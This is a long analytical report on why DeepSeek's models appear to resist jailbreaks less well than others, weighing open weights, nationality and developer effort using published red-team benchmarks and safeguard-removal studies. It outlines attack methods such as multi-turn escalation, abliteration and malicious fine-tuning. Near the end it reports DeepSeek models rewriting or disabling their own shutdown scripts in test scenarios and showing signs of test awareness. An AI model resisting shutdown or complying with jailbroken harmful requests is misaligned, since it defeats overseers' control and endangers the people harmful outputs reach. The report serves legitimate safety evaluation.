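# Open weights or nationality: what explains DeepSeek's weaker safeguards

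## Open weights, safeguards and the competing explanations

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and publishes them for anyone to download. Since it released its R1 model in January 2025, testers have repeatedly found that DeepSeek's models give harmful answers more readily than the leading American models, most of which can't be downloaded. People disagree about whether the cause is the open release, the company's nationality, or how much safety work it does.

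### What a developer publishes

A language model is a very large file of numbers, which engineers call parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model produces useful text. They hold everything the model has learned, including any tendency to refuse requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two American models. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters in a 60.8 GiB file and fits on a single data-centre chip, while the smaller needs only 16 GB of memory, which a laptop can have. The strongest open models are far bigger. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, says the hardware for running them at full capacity costs millions of dollars.

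The developer of a closed model keeps the file containing the model's weights, and customers send text to the model and get text back through a website or a programming interface (API). The developer of an open-weight model publishes that file under a licence. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), and that licence permits almost any use. Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that a developer can update, restrict or withdraw a closed model and see who is using it for what, but nobody can recall a published file.

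People can use DeepSeek's open-weight models through DeepSeek's own hosted service, through a cloud company that runs the same weights, or by self-hosting, which means running the weights on machines they own or rent. Testers use all three routes, and the choice can change the result.

### One request, two settings

Some safeguards are in the weights themselves. Developers train a model on harmful requests until it tends to decline them, and anyone who copies the weights copies this tendency too. For gpt-oss, OpenAI also filtered the training text, especially for hazardous biological knowledge, so that the model would learn less of it. Other safeguards operate around the model: input and output filters, logs, staff who review them, and account bans. Technical staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly separate model-based protections from "scaffolding-based" ones,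 and add a procedural group for the steps an organisation takes. OpenAI published a "model card" for gpt-oss rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems.

A user might ask for working ransomware and claim that it is homework for a security course. On a well-protected hosted service, the company can identify the account that sent the request. A classifier, a smaller program that sorts text into safe and unsafe, reads the prompt and may block it. If the prompt gets through, the model may refuse. If the model complies, a classifier that checks the output can cut the answer off. If the user keeps rewording the request, the company can see the attempts in its logs and close the account. Once staff understand the trick, they can change the classifier or retrain the model for every customer at once. Few hosted services have all of these safeguards, but the host can add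 any of them.

On a self-hosted copy, the only safeguard against the same request is the training in the weights. The user writes the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), keeps the only logs and can ask as often as they like. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested DeepSeek V4 Pro without using DeepSeek's own service. The model occasionally refused a hacking task, mostly in reverse engineering, but a small number of repeat attempts got round the refusal. If the model keeps refusing, the user can retrain it, and the developer cannot fix a copy that someone has already downloaded.

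A cloud company that rents out the weights falls in between, since its customers get whatever protections it chooses to install. OpenAI tells businesses that they may have to rebuild the protections OpenAI runs around its own products. DeepSeek now admits this too. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that the company's December 2026 risk policy treats hosted service and weight release as separate channels, because the guardrails on its servers do not come with the download.

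### Two meanings of "weaker safeguards"

A model can have weak safeguards in the sense that prompts easily trick it. Testers measure this by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests the model answers when each is wrapped in a jailbreak (a prompt written to get past refusals). *Security Stress Test* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported rates of 98 to 100 per cent against DeepSeek V4 Pro for requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. Anyone with API access could use it, so exploiting the weakness did not require downloading the model.

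A model's safeguards can also be weak because someone can remove them by changing its weights. One method is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of compliance. Another is "abliteration", a term Hadley uses in the title of the same article, which usually means finding the internal signal that accompanies refusal and deleting it. AISI's testers write that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, and OpenAI gave the same warning about its own American model. An attack success rate for the unmodified model doesn't measure this weakness. It is more useful to measure how much effort the removal takes and how dangerous the altered model is, which is why OpenAI maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss before releasing it.

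A model can have one of these weaknesses without the other. An open-weight model might withstand every known jailbreak and still lose its refusals after modest retraining, while a closed model might fall for crude prompts even though outsiders cannot access its weights. Publishing a model's weights makes its safeguards removable almost by definition, whether the publisher is in Hangzhou or San Francisco. Publication does not imply low resistance to jailbreaks, so that is the weakness the three explanations compete to explain.

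Commentators often conflate users' ability to alter an open model's safeguards with the model's poor resistance to jailbreaks. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a 2025 commentary from a Washington think tank, objects that DeepSeek's open design lets users alter its safety mechanisms. It supports this point with jailbreak results, including a Cisco test in which DeepSeek blocked none of the harmful prompts. But Cisco's prompts did not alter the model. The result is evidence of poor resistance, and it would be just as bad for a model that nobody could download.

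### Three explanations and how each would work

**Release format.** Downloaded weights do not include the filters, so when a tester compares them with a closed model that still has its filters, only the closed model has that layer of protection. This effect is real. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned but did not control, found that the August version of the model broke safety rules much more often without guardrails than behind a guarded API.

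However, this mechanism does not directly explain poor results from DeepSeek's own API, where the company can add any filter it likes. Open weights could still explain those results indirectly, because a developer who expects strangers to strip out the refusals has less reason to develop good ones. That incentive is plausible, but not every developer acts on it. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse and to resist jailbreaks even though it expected determined attackers to undo the work.

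Nationality could matter through the law, through the content a state wants blocked, or through pressure from customers and the public. Chinese rules on public AI services are strict, which weakens the legal explanation. Li and Xu explain in *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题* that companies whose services can sway public opinion or mobilise people, including generative AI providers, must file their algorithms with regulators and carry out security assessments. Webster calls the rules for services hosted inside China unusually well developed, above all on political censorship and monitoring. If legal duties alone determined the strength of safeguards, a hosted Chinese service should be more heavily guarded than an American one, at least on subjects that worry Beijing.

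Those duties apply to services, and a foreigner running a downloaded file is not offering a service to the Chinese public. The newest Chinese proposal affecting released models came on 16 October 2026, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports, with comments open until 15 November. MOFCOM's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), exempts technology already made public through open-sourcing. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, add that companies open-sourcing listed AI technology would get automatic licences, and that access through an API, app or website would fall outside the large-model controls. The draft would ban exports of AI-driven technology for generating malicious code, so the ministries are clearly concerned about misuse. But the controls govern which technology leaves China and do not set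 a standard for what downloaded chatbots must refuse. Webster notes that Beijing could stop weight releases altogether but allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3.

The state's choice of what to block may matter more. In September 2025 Huawei and Zhejiang University presented DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 built to satisfy Chinese content rules. *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) lists the model's targets as toxic speech, politically sensitive content and incitement to illegal behaviour. These overlap only partly with the weapons and hacking requests that foreign testers favour. A developer working to such a list could produce a model that refuses political requests more firmly than requests about pathogens. Webster observes that Chinese models do have some political restrictions in their weights, which suggests that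 their developers can train refusals when they have a reason to.

The CSIS commentary argues that the Communist Party's desire for speed and influence led DeepSeek to sacrifice protections. This explanation is harder to check, and the commentary offers no evidence from inside the company. Commercial pressure could also strengthen safeguards, since a Chinese developer that wants foreign business customers has to reassure them.

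**Developer effort.** Training a model to refuse harmful requests reliably takes money and time. The developer has to assemble training examples, pay people to attack the model, fix the weaknesses they find and perhaps delay the release. Two companies under the same laws and with the same licence can make very different choices about how much of this to do. FAR.AI found that an old jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek's model. This looks like a matter of priority, because the attack was already public and DeepSeek could have trained against it without a new law or closed weights. Concordia AI's comparison over time also suggests that effort matters. It found the August 2026 version of V4 Pro substantially safer than the April version, although the company was still Chinese and still committed to open weights.

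Effort is not fully independent of the other two explanations. Regulators, customers or the prospect of losing control over a model once its weights are released may affect how much a company spends on safety. Finding that DeepSeek did too little safety training would therefore not explain why.

### Four kinds of model

Crossing country with release format gives four cells, and each has at least one recent model in it.

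| | Open weights | Closed weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Chinese** | DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | Doubao, flagship versions (ByteDance) |
| **American** | Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) |

The explanations make different predictions about resistance to jailbreaks. "Weak" below means a high attack success rate relative to the other models.

| If the cause is mainly... | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Doubao | Nemotron 3 Ultra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
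|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release format | weak | strong | weak | strong |
| Country | weak | weak | strong | strong |
| Developer effort | depends on DeepSeek | depends on ByteDance | depends on Nvidia | depends on OpenAI |

Release format and country both predict weaker safeguards for DeepSeek V4 Pro than for GPT-5.6 Sol, so testing only those two models cannot show which explanation is right, however many prompts are used. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose DeepSeek's model answers 90 per cent of the attacked requests and OpenAI's answers 30 per cent. Format, country, effort or any mixture of them could explain the 60-point gap. Now suppose Nemotron 3 Ultra answers 80 per cent. It shares a country with OpenAI's model, so the 50-point gap between those two must come from format or from differences between Nvidia and OpenAI. Only 10 points separate it from DeepSeek's model, which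 has the same format, and those must come from country or from other differences between Nvidia and DeepSeek.

Effort is hard to test as an explanation because it fits any pattern of scores unless someone measures it separately. It does predict that safeguards will differ widely between developers that share a nationality and a policy on releasing weights, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models. It also predicts changes between versions from the same company.

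Open American models and closed Chinese ones would do most to separate the two explanations, but there are few of either. Webster remarks that American companies keep even their trailing models closed while China apparently shares its best. Part of the reason is that Chinese firms short of advanced chips struggle to serve many users, and an open release still brings them attention and investors. A developer's country therefore helps determine whether it releases its weights. Some testers do include open American models. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company commissioned from Superagent.sh, compares Nvidia's model with two Chinese ones.

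Even a full set of four would need careful interpretation. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that many Chinese labs first built on Llama, the open-weight model of the American company Meta, so a Chinese model may be partly American in origin. AISI also found that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking ability, so a tester who picks the newest model from each side may be comparing different generations. OpenAI has released both open and closed models, and comparing those would be cleaner because it holds the country fixed and comes closer than most pairings to holding the safety effort fixed too.

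## Jailbreak tests of DeepSeek, Llama and other models

### Cisco's 50 requests

DeepSeek's reputation for weak safeguards comes in large part from a test that Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published in January 2025, within two weeks of R1's release. The test also included Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight American model.

The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful tasks in areas such as cybercrime and misinformation. For each request, an automatic program searched for a jailbreak, and the model failed if the program found one. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from the answers, and used both software and people to check the failures. The tests cost less than $50. The 50 items were harmful requests, not common jailbreak prompts as Fortune (2025) described them; the program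 supplied the jailbreaks. Because the program searched for wording that worked, a high failure rate means that a persistent attacker eventually gets through, not that the model answers anyone who asks.

R1 failed on all 50 requests, Llama 3.1 405B on 96 per cent and OpenAI's o1-preview on 26 per cent. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists the other three models as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all closed, which each failed on at least 36 per cent. A reader commenting under Cisco's post objected that ChatGPT had failed on 86 per cent despite being closed.

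R1 failed 50 out of 50 requests and Llama failed 48 out of 50, a gap that chance could easily produce. If the two models were equally weak and the two attacks that Llama withstood had instead been placed at random among the 100 attempts, both would land on the same model about half the time, because 49 of the 99 attempts left after placing the first would belong to the same model. R1's 50 failures also don't establish a true failure rate of 100 per cent, since a model that withstood 6 per cent of such attacks would still fail all 50 about once in 22 tests. But chance can't account for the 37-request gap between R1 and o1-preview.

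Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". It listed reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought self-evaluation (the model works through a problem in steps and checks its work) and distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output). DeepSeek reportedly trained R1 for about $6 million. But Llama did almost as badly, and Meta neither trained it on a small budget nor built it as a reasoning model, so an expensive model can be about as easy to jailbreak as a cheap one. Reasoning training also doesn't have to ruin a model's refusals, since the best performer, o1-preview, was a reasoning model like R1.

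Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) found in *aiXamine* that one form of distillation cut a model's adversarial robustness score from 56.9 to 2.6. That score measures whether a model still classifies sentences correctly after someone has tampered with the wording. The full-size R1 was also the model DeepSeek distilled from, so the finding does little to explain why R1 failed Cisco's test.

### The American government's comparison

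The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, found a far wider gap in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for the US reference models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as evidence of American dominance.

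One of the four American models in the evaluation, gpt-oss, has open weights. If it took part in the jailbreak test and did well, open weights could hardly explain DeepSeek's 94 per cent. NIST's summary gives a single figure of 8 per cent for the American models, without naming them. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports ranges of 5 to 12 per cent for the American models and 95 to 100 per cent for DeepSeek's, also without a separate score for gpt-oss. If the 8 per cent is a plain average of all four American models, gpt-oss can't have scored above 32 per cent, even if the other three refused everything. If CAISI left gpt-oss out of this test, the result again compares open Chinese models with closed American ones.

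In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored open models, criticized CAISI's report for leaving out Llama and Mistral. He argued that including them would have shown that open models in general have fewer safety layers. He attributed DeepSeek's result to less spending on safety training, and added that gpt-oss-120b was "hilariously easy to jailbreak".

The results for gpt-oss-120b are more mixed. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 published attacks against ten models under the same conditions. The attacks succeeded against gpt-oss-120b 9.1 per cent of the time on average, and half of them never worked. However, one attack succeeded 82 per cent of the time and another 51 per cent. Someone who knows the right attack could therefore fairly call the model easy to break, even though CAISI could find it robust using a different technique.

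CAISI ran the models from local weights, according to Ticong. This can only be true of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, since outsiders can't download GPT-5 or Opus 4. Any filters around those two closed models would have improved their results. CAISI acknowledged, in a passage quoted by MeriTalk, that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations".

### Eight open-weight models

Cisco's next large study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), tested eight open-weight models and no closed ones. The researchers sent each model 1,024 single attack prompts. They then had an attacking model hold longer conversations with each one, typically starting with innocent questions and working towards the forbidden request. Another model judged the answers.

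| Model | Developer | Country | Single prompt | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Google | US | 15.3% | 25.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | US | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu AI | China | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | US | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | China | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | China | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | US | 16.7% | 87.0% |
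| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | France | 22.0% | 92.8% |

Every model in the table is open, so release format can't explain any of the differences in the last column. Country explains at most some of them. In long conversations, attacks succeeded an average of 71 per cent of the time against the three Chinese models and 52 per cent against the four American ones. The American average rises to 60 per cent without Gemma, which has only a billion parameters and may be too small to follow a long attack. The American models also differ from one another by much more than the two national averages do, and Llama did worse than DeepSeek. On single prompts, the national averages are less than two points apart.

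Chang and colleagues attribute the differences to the developers' priorities, based partly on each developer's technical documents. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta described steps against malicious fine-tuning, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not acknowledge safety or security. Zhipu had run safety benchmarks and admitted room for improvement. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral all have long-conversation rates of about 80 per cent or higher, and every other developer except Meta is below 55 per cent. Meta had told customers that they were responsible for tailoring safety to their own uses, which might explain the exception, though such an explanation is easy to find after seeing the scores. What a company writes about safety is also only a rough guide to how much work it did.

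The order of the models is more reliable than the exact figures, but it is also uncertain. When Cisco tested gpt-oss-20b again in 2026, the model failed 14.2 per cent of single prompts and 79.6 per cent of long conversations, about twice the November rates. The new long-conversation rate is almost identical to DeepSeek V3.1's in the table. Chang and colleagues had warned that repeat runs might give different results, and the two tests may not have used the same mix of attacks. Scores from different studies can't be put in one ranking, and a gap of 10 or 20 points within one study may not appear in a second run. Cisco also sells the protective software that both publications recommend, although that gives it no obvious reason to favour one country's models.

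### GLM-5.2 under unequal conditions

In July 2026 CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used 30 requests for help with hacking that had plainly malicious or unauthorised purposes. For each model, the testers chose the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without the jailbreak, and the jailbreak often made its answers less detailed. CAISI judged it potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open models it had evaluated. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than those models, but still much more often than the American ones.

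The testers then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks, each requiring it to build a working exploit for a known software flaw in up to 300 turns, and it never refused.

According to an appendix, CAISI did not run all the models under the same conditions in its safeguard tests. It used the closed American models (GPT-5.5 and several versions of Claude Opus) through cloud services with their system-level safeguards switched on, including specialised classifiers where the developer used them. It downloaded GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 and ran them on its own servers without system-level safeguards. CAISI warned that the developers' own APIs might give different results.

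Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American model's weights alone would answer 30 of 100 dangerous questions, and a classifier stops 25 of those answers. CAISI would record 5. A Chinese model with equally good refusal training and no classifier would score 30 and look six times worse. That is a fair comparison of how easily a criminal could misuse each model, because the criminal could self-host the Chinese one, but it is an unfair comparison of their safety training. The size of the distortion is unknown. CAISI could have measured it by also running the safeguard tests on the versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 it had access to for its capability tests, which had the system-level safeguards turned off.

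GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 are all Chinese open-weight models and were tested under the same conditions. Neither country nor release format can explain why GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks better, so the difference must come from the developers or their models. CAISI's safeguard tests included no open-weight American model for comparison.

A result from SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, seems to contradict CAISI's. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

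Task framing probably accounts for most of the disagreement. CAISI wrote its 30 hacking requests with an obviously bad purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI's exploit tasks gave no such purpose, and GLM-5.2 complied every time, as it did in SaferAI's tests. The model apparently responds to stated intent more than to the danger of the work. Defenders may want that behaviour. Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a break-in by OpenAI's agents. A model that helps with an exploit when asked plainly has not been jailbroken. Its developer has set different limits from Anthropic's, and SaferAI's result is evidence about those limits more than about how well the model resists tricks.

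### Open and closed models from the same developer

Deniz and colleagues tested open and closed models from both OpenAI and Google, so the two release formats can be compared within each company. They left the providers' content filters on and averaged the results of three kinds of jailbreak test. In one, called PAIR, an attacking model keeps rewriting the prompt based on the target's answers. Higher scores in this table mean stronger resistance.

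| Model | Developer | Country | Weights | Average | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | China | open | 99.5 | 99 |
| Claude 4.5 | Anthropic | US | closed | 98.5 | 96 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | US | open | 91.9 | 88 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | US | closed | 90.2 | 75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | US | open | 73.6 | 47 |
| Gemini 3 | Google | US | closed | 70.4 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | China | open | 51.8 | 11 |
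| GPT-4o | OpenAI | US | closed | 51.4 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | US | open | 47.8 | 2 |

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 within days of each other in August 2025, and the open model's average is higher by less than two points. Google's open Gemma 4 also scored slightly higher than its closed Gemini 3. If publishing the weights led a developer to neglect refusal training, the open model in each pair should score lower. However, gpt-oss-120b responded properly to only 15 per cent of one set of harmless questions about sensitive subjects, against 66 per cent for GPT-5 and 77 per cent for R1, so some of its resistance to attack may come from a general readiness to refuse.

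R1 looks less unusual here than in CAISI's test. R1 (Chinese, open-weight), GPT-4o (American, closed) and Llama 3.3 (American, open-weight) all score within four points of one another, and the two American models came out in the year before R1. The American models in CAISI's evaluation included GPT-5, which came out after R1's May 2025 update and scores far higher than R1 in this table.

Alibaba's result is hard to explain by country. All five Qwen3.5 models scored between 98 and 100, above every closed American model in the ranking, though Claude 4.5 came within a fraction of a point. In the *Jailbreak Foundry* tests, an average of 71 per cent of attacks had succeeded against an earlier Alibaba model, Qwen3-14B. The two studies used different attacks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, and Alibaba may have trained the newer models against the particular public attacks used to test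 them. Even so, a Chinese company that publishes its weights can evidently produce a model that resists those attacks.

Safeguards also vary among DeepSeek's own models. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), jailbreaks succeeded 9.6 per cent of the time against DeepSeek V3.2 and 45.3 per cent of the time against a variant called V3.2-Speciale. Without a jailbreak, V3.2 gave harmful answers to 0.3 per cent of requests and Speciale to 11.7 per cent. The company, country and release policy were the same for both, so the difference must come from how DeepSeek built the two models.

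Evidence is more limited on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the American open model most similar to DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the study that Ubicloud commissioned, an AI agent devised about a dozen attacks for each model and each type of failure. It jailbroke Nemotron in 2 of 12 attempts, Kimi K2.6 in 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 9 and the closed Claude Opus 4.8 in 1. But in a separate set of attempts to elicit harmful content, Nemotron failed 8 of 12, compared with 9 for DeepSeek and 6 for Kimi. The agent chose different attacks for each model, and the testers counted harmful material in a model's visible reasoning even when its final answer was a refusal. With so few attempts, the results show at most that DeepSeek did worst on both tests and that Nemotron did not consistently do better than Kimi, the other Chinese model.

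Closed models can have weak safeguards too. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Cisco, CAISI and Ubicloud tests and Deniz and colleagues' jailbreak ranking include no closed Chinese models, such as ByteDance's Doubao, so nobody can tell whether Chinese companies that keep their weights private do better than those that publish them.

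Two tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro produced very different results. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight systems 264 harmful prompts, first plainly and then rewritten with eleven known single-prompt attacks. The attacks raised the share of unsafe answers across all eight from 11.1 to 18.7 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B did no worse under attack than without it, while gpt-oss-120b got worse by 3.3 points. But *Security Stress Test* reports that FAR.AI jailbroke the same DeepSeek model almost every time, using three attacks that needed no advanced expertise.

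This is partly because Maple and colleagues measured the change in a model's behaviour, so a model that already gives many unsafe answers can still show no decline. They also caution that a model may fail to understand a disguised request, or refuse because it recognises the style of a jailbreak. Their result is an average over widely known attacks, whereas FAR.AI reported the attacks that worked. The average is useful to a developer comparing models, although an attacker needs only one successful method.

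## The same model with and without its safeguards

When testers compare models from different developers, some other difference can always explain the result. Testing one model twice, with its safeguards on and then off, avoids this problem because the developer, the country and the weights stay the same.

### Concordia's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, the version released on 13 August 2026, with and without its safeguards. Concordia's report includes 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026): 16 of the model's abilities, 13 of its behaviour and 7 of its resistance to attack. They covered hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of human control.

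Adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusted each attempt to get past the model's refusals, lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. Guardrails around the model raised its robustness by between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. In a separate test with no jailbreak, the model worked on a task in an environment containing a script that would later shut it down. It rewrote the script in 40 per cent of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12 per cent with them.

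Concordia mentions "additional guardrails" and a "guarded API" in its summary but does not say who built them. Faisal (2026) attributes them to DeepSeek in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*. That seems likely, since DeepSeek commissioned the work and Concordia did all of it through an API. If so, the results show roughly how much protection DeepSeek can give its own customers. If someone else supplied the guardrails, the results show only what a host could add.

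Concordia judged the model with guardrails on to be at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models it tested, presumably Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. The summary has no such finding for GPT 5.6 Sol, the closed American model in the comparison. It also leaves unclear whether GLM and Kimi had their own guardrails. If they had none, DeepSeek had an advantage in the comparison. DeepSeek's model had become much better at declining to persuade people on harmful topics, but was still clearly behind the others.

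DeepSeek paid for the assessment. Concordia says the two companies agreed the fee in advance, and that DeepSeek had no say in the tests and could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia still has an incentive to please future clients, but a client is unlikely to want a reported drop of 40 to 65 points.

Testing through the API is a more serious limit. Concordia's testers could send prompts and read replies, but they did not retrain the model, so even the "unguarded" version kept its trained refusals, which someone with the weights could also remove.

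The model also often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, especially in the shutdown test, where Faisal reports such signs in 80 per cent of the unguarded runs. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, the 40 per cent figure underestimates the rate in ordinary use, and Concordia advises caution in interpreting that figure. Test awareness could also have made the model refuse more jailbreaks than it otherwise would, but it can't account for the harmful answers that the attackers obtained.

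### How much release format can explain

Release format can explain the 18.2 to 47.3 points that the guardrails added, since a self-hosted copy lacks them. The same range roughly indicates the distortion in tests such as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which ran the Chinese models without system-level safeguards and the American ones with them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that deliberately uses a similar setup. Its testers use closed models through the developers' own services and run open ones locally without safety classifiers, because a motivated attacker could do the same. In such a test, DeepSeek V4 Pro could score tens of points lower than an identical model that DeepSeek had kept closed and guarded, depending on the attacks and the quality of the filters.

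The guardrails restored only part of what the model lost under attack. Scores fell by roughly 40 points or more in every subject, and the guardrails restored only 18.2 points in the subject where they helped least. If Concordia measured the loss and the recovery on the same scale, that subject remained more than 20 points below its original score. Self-hosting can't explain that gap. Running the same attacks on GPT 5.6 Sol, with and without its filters, would show whether the gap is unusually large.

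Openness alone also can't explain FAR.AI's near-total success against V4 Pro in May 2026, because FAR.AI attacked the model through DeepSeek's official API. According to *Security Stress Test*, the model refused every direct request there, but the already public jailbreak worked and took an attacker only about 15 minutes.

### The improvement between April and August

Concordia found the August version of V4 Pro safer than the April one. The country and release format were the same for both versions, so neither can explain the difference. The obvious explanation is that DeepSeek did more safety work. FAR.AI published its results between the two releases, so outside criticism may have prompted some of that work, though this is a guess.

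The August model's greater capability may also explain some of the improvement. In a table from Nvidia, it scored 60.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, when it could use tools. The earlier V4 Pro, which the table labels a preview, scored 48.2. A more capable model may be better at spotting a disguised harmful request, or a test, without any extra safety training. Concordia also found the August model less capable of covert manipulation because its attempts were easier to notice, so that part of the improvement has little to do with safeguards.

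Concordia's summary also gives no before-and-after figure for jailbreaks. The model may have improved mainly in how it behaves when nobody is attacking it, in which case the progress is weaker evidence of jailbreak resistance. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that Concordia warned the gains depend on safeguards that skilled attackers can get around.

Fangcun AI, another Chinese group, found improvement in a later DeepSeek model in tests that DeepSeek did not fund. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes 34 evaluations that the group ran on V4.1 Flash-1017 through the public API. The model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including blackmail scenarios. These tests measured how the model behaves as an agent, so they support the idea that DeepSeek is putting in more effort but do not show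 that its models have become harder to jailbreak.

Fangcun's results also show how much a model's behaviour can change with the conditions around it, even when its weights stay the same. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, V4.1 Flash disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2 per cent.

### OpenAI's attack on its own open model

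Concordia left the refusals in the weights intact, but OpenAI removed them from a copy of gpt-oss before releasing the model in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) wanted to learn how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model. Developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, had estimated possible harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues objected that this tests only the model as released, which a determined attacker would retrain.

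The researchers called their method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

In the first stage, they trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing unsafe prompts. The altered model refused almost none, and its general abilities remained intact. Earlier researchers had shown that this was possible with other open models, and people had already published "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek's R1 models.

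Closed weights don't fully prevent users from removing a model's safeguards. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) described the guardrails of R1 as illusory, along with those of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, three closed models that customers could fine-tune. But the developers of closed models can restrict or end the fine-tuning service.

In the second stage, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the altered model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. They also compared the altered model's biology scores with those of three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

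| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how (Tacit Knowledge) | one point higher | about the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | lower | slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats (Gryphon Free Response) | lower | no clear difference from all three |
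| Solving problems in experts' own procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | lower | clearly higher |
| Average of four outside biology tests (SecureBio) | about the same | 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | lower | not compared |

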